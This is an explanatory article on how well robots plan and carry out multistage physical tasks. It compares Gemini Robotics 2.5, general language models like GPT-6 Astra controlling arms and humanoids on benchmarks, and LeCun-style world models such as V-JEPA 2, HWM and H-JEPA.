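To change a bulb, a robot has to unscrew the old one and screw in the new one. If the two steps are independent and the robot gets one attempt at each, it will complete both about 33% of the time. Poor planning wouldn't explain the failures, since the plan has two obvious steps.

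*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more dexterous version on 10 November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%. Success at taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. These are large gains in skills that planning methods assume the robot already has.

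### The Mercedes-Benz production lines

Google DeepMind also tried the new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in its matching container. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

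*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model had improved greatly after a few weeks of further training and got only slightly worse when it moved to the real line. That is encouraging for factories, which can take a few weeks to prepare a robot for one job. It is less relevant to a household robot that must handle a new request every hour.

The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one attempt, and Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts there were or how long they took. If an attempt is one bracket, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake about 66% of the time. If an attempt is a whole set of ten, it would have to get about 99.6% of brackets right.

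The job required little multistage planning in either case, because the production line determined the order and each bracket had a set destination. The robot had to recognise parts in a jumbled bin, grip them and remember where it was in the sequence, which is useful and difficult. But picking up one bracket did not depend on how the robot had handled the last, whereas taking the medicine depends on opening the drawer first. A better test of planning would be to leave one bin empty and put the spare brackets in a closed cupboard behind a trolley, so that the robot had to move the trolley and open the cupboard before it could pick up a bracket.

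## General language models that control robots directly

The robot at Mercedes-Benz ran on a model trained with robot recordings. Since September 2026, researchers have also connected robots to general language models, with no trained movement model in between. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was the first general language model to control robots well this way. Astra uses camera images to choose where the robot's hand should go next, checks where it ended up and continues from there. It usually identifies what a task requires, and the failures that researchers describe come mostly from the movements.

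### What changed in September

General models could already program robots. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year before, though it struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely. Controlling an arm directly was much harder. In July, Anthropic found that newer models were better at reaching for and gripping objects but still completed at most 5.5% of whole tasks.

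*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the change by connecting several models to the same simulated two-armed robot. The 42 tasks came from a benchmark introduced in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Astra each ran 2,100 episodes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of them and Astra in 22.48%, which put Astra ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The software around the two language models was identical, so it can't explain the gap.

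### How the model moves the arm

In this set-up, each turn works as follows:

1. The model receives three camera images, the position and angle of each gripper, and a written record of its earlier turns.
2. It requests a new position for one or both grippers and adds a note giving its reason.
3. Ordinary software rejects the request if the arm can't reach that position. Otherwise it works out the joint movements and carries them out.
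4. The next message contains new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target.

The model has no ready-made "pick" or "open drawer" command to call, and nothing measures distances for it. To open a drawer, it has to estimate from the images where the handle is, request a position in front of it, correct the error, request that the fingers close, and then request a position further back. It can make up to 100 requests per episode.

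The software's main job is *inverse kinematics*, which means finding joint angles that put the gripper in a given place. As *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) describes the division of labour, the model supplies numerical targets for the hand, and a generic controller converts them into motion. For a flat arm with two sections of lengths *a* and *b*, the elbow has to bend from straight by an angle *e*, where

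cos *e* = (*x*² + *y*² − *a*² − *b*²) / 2*ab*

and the target is *x* forward of the shoulder and *y* above it. If both sections are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm forward and 30 cm up, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends 90 degrees. Two poses achieve this. The upper arm can lie flat with the forearm pointing up, or the upper arm can point up with the forearm lying flat.

The formula uses only geometry and doesn't account for surrounding objects, so it could send the elbow through a cupboard door. Real controllers add some checks, but *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that its controller did not guarantee a collision-free path. In one of the paper's tests, Astra reached too far for a drawer handle and drove the arm into the corner of the cabinet.

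Astra can also write a program that keeps running while the model reasons. In a pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) had Astra write a control program that sent 30 hand targets a second and stopped the robot if a movement looked unsafe. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that played a simulated piano with two five-fingered hands, sending commands to 45 joints 20 times a second. Astra improved this second program over repeated trials in simulation.

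Language models control robots less well when they write the whole control program in advance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had Astra control a real two-armed robot that had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the right one of two containers. Astra first wrote a conventional program to find the objects, plan a path and follow it. The program succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, while Astra succeeded in 90% when it set the movements itself from the camera images. The program usually identified the right object but failed on awkward shapes such as clamps, because it could handle only the cases that Astra had anticipated.

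### Where Astra succeeds and fails

Astra's scores on RoboDojo vary widely between kinds of task. The table compares them with those of DM0.5, the best specialised robot model on the leaderboard at the time.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
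| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra did far better than the robot models on tasks where the robot had to interpret something. It arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot model exceeded 5%. Astra had some help, because it was given a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, which the robot models were not.

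Astra completed only about one in 12 of the long tasks, which are the closest to the medicine errand. GalaxeaVLA, the best robot model for such tasks, completed almost a third. Individual failures suggest that Astra's problem is something other than planning. In a task based on mahjong, Astra picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play, which is the part that needs thought, but it completed none of its attempts. The best robot model completed 90%.

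In the tower-building task, Astra succeeded 2% of the time and the best robot model 79%. In the example that Zhang and colleagues describe, Astra knocked over the tower it had already built while reaching for the next block. Its steps were in the right order, but it failed to predict what its arm would do on the way. This fits LeCun's October claim that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions.

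Zhou and colleagues found more failures of this kind. When Astra had to put a mug in a microwave, it kept trying to grasp the mug from above, although the open door was in the way. They also built tasks that are simple to understand but need careful turning and aligning, and Astra succeeded at 11.1% of them. On real robots, with no demonstrations, it was reliable at basic picking and placing but succeeded only 40% of the time overall.

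Some of this clumsiness comes from a lack of information. On tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a cable, Astra succeeded in 14% of 100 attempts with cameras alone. Adding the measured forces on the gripper, written out as numbers, raised that to 50%. Adding distance measurements raised success on another set of tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%, though each figure comes from only 40 attempts. Astra itself didn't change, so a test with cameras alone underestimates what it can do with better sensors.

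A hint can help too. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. "Lift the pot" is a correct step, but it doesn't specify where to hold the pot, which most people would not need to be told. This makes the failure hard to classify as a mistake in choosing steps or in carrying out the movement.

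#### Whether demonstrations help

Robot models learn from demonstrations, so researchers tried showing some to Astra, with conflicting results. On five tasks, Zhou and colleagues raised its success rate from 64% to 86% by giving it video frames, written steps and a record of the arm's movements. Written steps alone raised it to 78%, but with 50 attempts per setting, that smaller gain could be chance. Across 34 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that one demonstration with images lowered the success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and one in text lowered it to 12.9%.

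Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that did not fit the new scene. They also suggest that an example adds little when Astra already understands the task but is not precise enough. *VICTR* also reports that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, and proposes that a record of Astra's own attempts would be more useful.

Astra seems able to learn from an attempt while making it. Zhang and colleagues interfered with its senses or movements in eight scenes that it could already solve. It succeeded in six of the eight when the camera images were mirrored, and in four when the directions of its controls were reversed. In one of those four, it wrote a note that it had confused forward and back. Eight scenes are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a robot that could only replay practised movements would probably fail with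 its controls reversed.

### A humanoid doing housework

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the broadest test so far of general models in household work. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, had tested general models on physical robot arms in October with AA-Robotics v0.1. In the November test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, each model works as a coding agent and controls a simulated Unitree G1, the type of humanoid used in HomeBody. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

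For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It can save notes and code as it goes, but keeps nothing else. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Details of the task also change, such as the melody to play or the height of the shelf. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the practice files, so the model can't use what it learned in one attempt in the next.

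| Model | Episodes completed, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

In every episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also completed every episode of three other tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No laundry ended up in the washing machine.

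The ten tasks make quite different demands.

| Task | What the robot has to work out | What its body has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | Which keys to press, in order | Press narrow keys |
| Chess | A checkmate in one move | Move a piece and let go |
| Abacus | A sum | Slide small beads |
| Box to shelf | Which shelf | Carry a box and set it down |
| Dishwasher | Very little | Grip a dish and stand it in a rack |
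| Laundry | Whether any pieces are left | Gather loose cloth and push it into a drum |
| Conveyor | When the cart is in reach | Fit a part exactly |
| Pour-over coffee | How fast to pour | Tilt a kettle smoothly |
| Watering plants | Which pots still need water | Carry a kettle and pour |
| Walking | A clear route | Walk |

None of these tasks is much of a test of multistage planning. Watering the plants comes closest, because the robot has to remember which pots it has watered and save enough water for the rest, but it can visit them in any order. The chess task needs one move, though for a capture the robot has to clear the square first.

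The dishwasher task needs even less planning. The robot has to pick up one dish and put it in a rack, and any chatbot could write those steps. The models must have failed at the movements, or the robot's hands made the task too hard. Artificial Analysis could find out which by having people control the same simulated robot through the same camera. If people also dropped the dishes, the result would be weak evidence about the models.

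Loading a dishwasher is one of LeCun's examples, and on this evidence he is still right about it. His definition of planning includes the movements, so a robot that can't get a plate into a rack has failed to plan.

### Real arms

The company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0 on real two-armed robots. iFeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, at 41.2%. The robots try each of 16 tasks 30 times, so these rates correspond to roughly 94 and 198 successes out of 480, a difference too large to be due to chance.

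The newer model made its biggest gain in picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Cloth is hard to plan for because every pull changes its shape, and a corner that slips can undo several earlier steps.

Two of the tasks where GPT-6.2 Astra improved are more relevant to planning. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. This is similar to the string-pulling test in which cats could get a treat by pulling a single string. In the other, the robot tilts a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. Both tasks require an action that is useful only for what it makes possible next. However, a model might have learned the towel trick from text, and a fairer repeat of the cat experiment would add a second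 towel with nothing on it.

RoboCurve also tests models on physical robots. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes the company as an independent alternative to the demonstration videos that AI labs publish. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in RoboCurve's first trials, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Both tasks have the same written plan: pick up the object, move it over and put it down. The bowl allows an error of several centimetres but the slot does not, so precision accounts for almost all of the difference between the 95% and 10% success rates.

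RoboCurve has since tested newer models on RoboDojo-RC, a version of RoboDojo with real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the benchmark's hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, apparently including failed attempts. Playground estimates that a success rate of nine in ten would reduce these figures to about three minutes and $12 "purely by failing less", which makes sense only if a single attempt already costs about $12.

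Playground forecasts that within a year, language models will reach nine in ten if the pace since September continues, or about a quarter if they return to the slower pace of the previous two years. The faster forecast projects twelve months ahead from less than three months of data, so it is more an illustration of where the recent pace would lead than a prediction.

### Whether one model can do both jobs

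Roboticists disagree about how much of robot control general language models will handle. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything. Shen said it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is too big to run on the robot, which would still need a small model of its own in case the connection dropped. Haoxiang You of Yale said in the same article that Astra was "not very useful" yet, but had shocked people in the field.

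The objection about speed is serious. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 10.1 seconds per decision on Ember-0, long enough for the rolling bottle in the earlier example to travel a metre. GPT-6 Astra averaged 15 seconds. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, it would reach one second in about a year and a tenth of a second in about two, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

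Walking is much more demanding. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra controlled 30 seconds of movement in simulation. This took 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The researchers had to pause the simulated physics while Astra worked, which is impossible with a real robot. According to Huxiu, an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot 50 times a second lasted five seconds.

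Dividing the work reduces delay and cost. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which Astra chooses subgoals, π0.5 carries them out and a small third model checks whether each is finished. The system succeeded in 79% of episodes on RoboMME, a memory benchmark. Jedlicki and colleagues reached 92% on the same benchmark by having Astra set the hand positions itself, but the divided system called Astra fewer than four times per episode and took about 81 seconds. The Galbot Team also found that sharing control with π0.5 used 45% fewer tokens than direct control on the same 50 RoboDojo scenes, about 12 million per scene instead of 23 million.

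Faster models alone would not solve the problem of movement quality. In the simulated test that Wallstreetcn reports, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0%, so the ability is not unique to OpenAI's models. Both beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four general models in the test lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at complex handling such as opening doors and pouring.

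Errors on real robots can also be expensive. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt.

However, the models are quickly getting better at what they do badly. Playground finds that precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, and that the best system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months. A slow model also doesn't have to approve every movement. It can write fast software and leave it running, as *VICTR*'s control program and the piano player show. If that software can react well enough to catch a slipping bottle, the model itself won't have to be quick. Toropov's results suggest that such software is still difficult to write when the cases are hard to foresee.

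The choice between one model and two matters less for multistage planning than for engineering. *VICTR* calls Astra "already a capable high-level reasoner and planner" and identifies physical execution as the bottleneck. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer said: "Ordering the steps is the easy part." This is true of making tea, but it is less obvious for a job with dozens of dependent steps, and few of the tests on real robots have included one.

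### Whether the models trained on robot data

Astra's success is weaker evidence of what a general language model can do if OpenAI trained it on large amounts of robot data. Zhang and colleagues did no robot training of their own, but OpenAI may have done some beforehand. *VICTR* states that Astra had never trained on the kind of robot used in the study. Training on other arms could still have helped, since a request to move a gripper five centimetres forward means much the same on most of them.

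Playground's index offers indirect evidence. It rates robot-control systems from their benchmark results, much as chess ratings rank players, so that

odds of outscoring a rival = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Across 21 language models, robot ratings mostly rise with coding skill, which makes sense for coding agents. The rank correlation is 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

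The newest models control robots better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the prediction, which multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above it, which multiplies its odds by about three. General intelligence scores don't explain the excess either. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

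Playground believes that labs have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that the cause can't be identified from public results. The company offers evaluations to model makers, so it benefits if they compete on its index. Its explanation is still plausible, since Huxiu reports that OpenAI, which once closed its robotics team because robot data was too expensive, now plans to build humanoids.

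There are explanations other than robot training, particularly for the first Astra. It was released before October, and the models from that period are mostly close to the coding trend. When OpenAI launched Astra, it showed three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, according to Williams. An AI model that has learned how parts fit together in design software may need little extra training to judge where a gripper should go. The case for robot training is stronger for the November models.

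If OpenAI trained Astra on robot data, that would strengthen LeCun's claim that text alone can't teach physical skill, because robot data is the kind of input he says is missing. He has also argued that language models need training for every situation they will face, and he could say that OpenAI provided it. But his strongest claim, that no language model would succeed at physical tasks, would still be wrong, although he might not count Astra as a language model. Robot training would make it more like a vision-language-action model that can also write code and hold a conversation.

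Outsiders could test this without access to the training data. They could build a robot with an unusual body, too new to appear in any recordings, and tell the model only what the robot's controls do. Performance should drop much more for a model that relied on practice with ordinary arms than for one that works out the geometry itself.

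## Planning by predicting the results of actions

In one of its RoboDojo tests, GPT-6 Astra knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block. A robot that predicted the collision could have chosen another path. LeCun wants robots to try out movements in a world model before making them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that LeCun sees the purpose of such a model as letting a machine predict the results of its actions.

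LeCun and his collaborators have built systems that plan this way. The systems can use a real robot arm to pick up a cup and put it somewhere else, or to open a drawer, given only a picture of the desired result. These tasks are much shorter than the medicine errand.

### Searching for actions in a model

The systems use an older engineering method called *model predictive control*:

1. The planner generates many possible sequences of actions.
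2. The world model predicts the state that each sequence would lead to.
3. The planner scores each predicted state by its distance from the goal.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence.
5. The robot looks again, and the process starts over from the new state.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that minimise

‖P(*z*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) − *g*‖

Here *z* is a list of numbers describing the current state, *g* is the same kind of list for the goal, and P is the model's prediction after *t* actions. The bars mean adding up the differences between the two lists, ignoring minus signs.

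Suppose a robot's hand has to reach a drawer handle 20 cm to its right and 10 cm above it. Each action moves the hand 10 cm, and the planner looks three actions ahead.

| Sequence | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 30 right, 0 up | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Up, up, right | 10 right, 20 up | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Right, right, up | 20 right, 10 up | 0 |

The robot carries out the first "right" of the last sequence, but the motor is weak and the hand moves only 8 cm. The planner therefore starts its next search from 8 cm instead of 10. Starting from the hand's actual position, which is called closed-loop control, keeps a small error in the model or the motor from ruining the plan.

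A real robot arm can move in any direction by any amount, so the planner can't list every sequence of movements. It usually predicts the results of a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best, tests variations on those in the same way, and repeats this several times.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun thinks it is a mistake for a world model to predict the next camera image pixel by pixel. In his conversation with Manyika, he explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. Many details in a frame are also unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree outside the kitchen window.

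Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has two parts. An *encoder* turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a *predictor* estimates the representation of what comes next or of a hidden part of the image. Training adjusts both to make the predictions accurate, so the encoder tends to drop unpredictable details.

This creates a problem called *collapse*. If the encoder turned every image into the numbers (5, 5), the predictor could predict (5, 5) every time and never be wrong. The model would be useless for planning, because every state would appear to be at distance zero from the goal. Researchers therefore add something to training to prevent collapse. According to French Tech Journal's *LeWorldModel*, the training formula for LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model, has just two terms, one that rewards accurate predictions and one that keeps the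 representations spread out.

Collapse can also be partial. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on videos of robot arms in many different rooms. The encoder kept information about the room, which stays the same throughout a video and is easy to predict, but discarded information about the moving arm. The resulting plans scored zero. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to work out which action the robot had taken from two successive representations, which is impossible unless the encoder keeps information about the arm.

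Dropping details is a risk as well as an advantage, because training rewards the encoder for keeping information that is predictable, which may not be the information the task needs.

### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta researchers including LeCun, gave the first detailed test of this approach on real robot arms. The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters to predict the hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a smaller predictor to learn how actions change a scene, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The robot videos included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or the outcome.

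The team then ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The user set the goal with a photograph of the desired result. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per task, next to those of Octo, a vision-language-action model that also accepts goal images.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
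| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the pick-and-place task includes grasping. The scores may depend heavily on details of the set-up, such as which goal images the robot received. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

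Each action took 16 seconds to plan on a single graphics card. For comparison, the researchers adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model, to control the same arm. Cosmos took four minutes per action while trying only a tenth as many possibilities, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case against generating full video, at least on speed.

For pick-and-place tasks, the robot needed two photographs besides the one of the final goal. One showed the object in the gripper and the other showed it near its destination. The robot worked towards the first photograph for four actions, the second for ten and the final goal for four. Planning took 16 seconds per action, or nearly five minutes for all 18.

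People had therefore done the multistage part of the planning by deciding that the robot should grasp the object, carry it and then put it down, and by setting roughly how long each stage should last. In the timed tests, the planner planned only one action ahead. For the medicine errand, someone would have to supply pictures of the open drawer and of the medicine in the robot's hand before the robot had opened the drawer or picked up the medicine.

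The result also complicates LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video and still dropped or missed the cup in a fifth of its attempts. A child can also touch things and act on them, and more hours of video may not make up for the lack of that experience.

### Why the robot needed extra pictures

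Picking up an object often means moving away from the goal first. Suppose a hand is 20 cm along a table, a cup is at 0 cm and a plate is at 30 cm. The goal image shows both the hand and the cup at the plate, so the hand starts 10 cm from its goal position and the cup starts 30 cm from its own, for a total distance of 40 cm.

| Plan | Hand | Cup | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the plate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
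| Go to the cup | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Go to the cup, grip it, carry it to the plate | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead to find the third plan will choose the first. The hand will stop at the plate without the cup, because every move from there makes the score worse.

Looking further ahead helps in principle, but the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly. If a robot hand can move 10 cm left, move 10 cm right, grip or release, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six actions and more than a trillion of 20. Predictions also become less reliable, because the model bases each one on its previous prediction, including any errors. A nearer goal, such as a photograph of the hand gripping a cup, avoids both problems because the planner does not have to look as far ahead.

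### Finding the intermediate goals automatically

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a paper from Meta and three universities, replaces those photographs with predictions. (French Tech Journal lists LeCun as a co-author.) The paper's system, HWM, has two world models. The lower one predicts the result of each small movement. The upper one represents a whole stretch of movement with just four numbers and predicts its result.

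The upper planner receives only a photograph of the final result and searches for two stretches of movement that would lead to it. The predicted state after the first stretch becomes the lower planner's goal. After the robot makes one small movement, both levels plan again. The researchers chose moments at random from each training video, without labelling useful intermediate goals, and trained the upper model to predict from each chosen moment to the next.

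The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts for each object and 35 for the drawer. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| System | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, final photograph only | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| One level, with a human-made intermediate goal | 80% | 80% | – |
| Two levels, final photograph only | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5, instruction in words | 68% | 36% | – |

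The single-level planner never placed the cup or the box, even though it planned six steps ahead. When it was given a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal, it succeeded 80% of the time. Its model could therefore predict the movements well enough, and the earlier failures came from the search. The two-level system found most of these intermediate goals by itself.

This is evidence that a machine can plan a multistage physical task by prediction, without people supplying the stages. It meets LeCun's definition of planning, which most results from language models do not clearly meet. But the stages are very short, because the upper model trained on clips of up to four seconds, so its two stages cover about four seconds of recorded movement. Opening a drawer was a whole task for the robot, but it is only one of the nine steps in the medicine errand. The robot also never had to open a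 drawer to reach something inside it.

HWM did about as well as π0.5 with the cup and better with the box, despite being trained on far less data. But the two systems received their goals in different forms, and the forecasting group FutureSearch notes that the comparison leaves out the leading language models.

When the researchers let the upper level use more than four numbers to describe a stretch of movement, it could represent more complicated plans, but it also generated intermediate goals that the lower level couldn't reach.

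### Learning what each level can ignore

LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn its own levels of planning. H-JEPA, which researchers at AMI Labs and several universities released in October 2026, partly solves this problem. Each level of H-JEPA learns its own representation, unlike the two levels of HWM, which share one. H-JEPA's higher levels predict further ahead.

In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the model's higher levels kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, though nobody had specified what they should keep. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses the maze, so their exact pose is hard to predict far ahead.

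A single-level planner reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it in 73% and used less computing power. A three-level system whose levels shared one representation, as in HWM, succeeded a little over half as often as H-JEPA. When H-JEPA's top level only measured distance from the goal and the lowest level did all the planning, the success rate was 22%, so the robot needed the intermediate goals as well as the better measure of distance.

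The results were weaker for handling objects. In two simulated tasks, pushing a block and moving a cube, the higher levels discarded little detail, apparently because everything in the scene changed at similar speeds. The same might happen in kitchen tasks, since the hand and the object it carries move together. Adding a third level made the block-pushing results much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

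People also chose how the levels divide time. Each step at one level always covers two steps at the level below, whether or not anything important happens. A person would more likely divide the errand when the drawer opens.

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA by planning movements for recorded scenes and measuring how closely each planned path followed the one a human operator had taken. The two-level version did better than the single-level one. The researchers haven't yet used H-JEPA to control a physical robot, so the results don't show whether a robot following the two-level version's plans would pick anything up.

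### How far ahead the models can predict

LeCun argued that a language model's errors build up as its answer gets longer. World models have the same weakness. The first three rows below show success at pushing a T-shaped block into position in simulation, and the last three at navigating unfamiliar mazes.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Block, 25 time steps from goal | 84% | 89% |
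| Block, 50 time steps | 55% | 78% |
| Block, 75 time steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, short route | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, medium route | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, long route | 44% | 83% |

Adding a second level slows the decline but doesn't stop it. To predict two seconds ahead, HWM's lower model makes up to 16 predictions in a row, while its upper model makes one. The lower model is more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model is more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. Making a single-level model bigger didn't help. One slightly larger than the two-level system solved only 15% of the longest block tasks.

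An independent reproduction, *vjepa2-hwm*, supports the claim about prediction more than the claim about planning. When predicting 3.5 seconds ahead, the upper model had 23% lower error than the lower model. The developer also compared the direction of the first planned movement with that of the human operator's movement, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. That score rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. The measure is harsh because a good plan can differ from what the operator did, but the gain is small even so.

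Other recent work extends parts of the method. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) tests planning up to 15 steps ahead on four simulated tasks and finds that its model outperforms earlier ones at that length. *FF-JEPA* (2026) replaces the goal photograph with intermediate goals that it learns to predict from a few demonstrations, but people have to show the robot each new task. *LeWAM* (2026) combines planning with learned movement on simulated and physical robots, but leaves splitting longer tasks into subgoals to future work.

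Another option is to replace the slow search with a network trained to choose good actions directly, but this can introduce new faults. If the network learns to reach the goal exactly at the end of its planning period, and that period restarts each time the robot observes the scene, the robot may never reach the goal. *LePlanner* (2026) calls this "horizon-reset procrastination".

AMI Labs has raised expectations well beyond these results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. In September, Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

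### Whether language models already have a world model

The case for training a separate world model is weaker if language models already contain one. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because the term is loosely defined. According to Huxiu's *世界模型* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks.

Mitchell also doubts that language models have a usable world model, because they make many mistakes with maps and physical scenes. The article describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour. If it had learned a map of the city, it should have been able to avoid a closed street easily. The study is good evidence that a system can give the right answers without an accurate world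 model, though we can infer little from it about models that also learn from images, code and much else.

The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum points out in the same article that nobody designed language models for everyday jobs such as folding clothes. Three months later, however, GPT-6.2 Astra used a real robot to spread out a T-shirt. Astra also adapted when researchers mirrored its camera images or reversed its controls. This is hard to explain without some ability to relate actions to results, even if that ability is too imprecise to keep a tower of blocks standing.

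A language model could also write a world model as a program. It would describe the kitchen in a physics simulator, try several actions there and choose the best. This is model predictive control with a different kind of model. Astra has already done parts of this. In HomeBody, it built a simulated copy of a kitchen, which served as a map rather than a place to test movements. In another study, it improved its piano-playing program through repeated trials in simulation.

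People can read and correct such a program. If the drawer's width is wrong, someone can change the number, whereas the width would be hard to find in a JEPA representation. But the language model would have to estimate things it can't see, such as how heavy the milk carton is or whether the drawer sticks. Cloth and liquids are also hard to simulate accurately. A model that learns from video may pick up some of this without anyone describing it.

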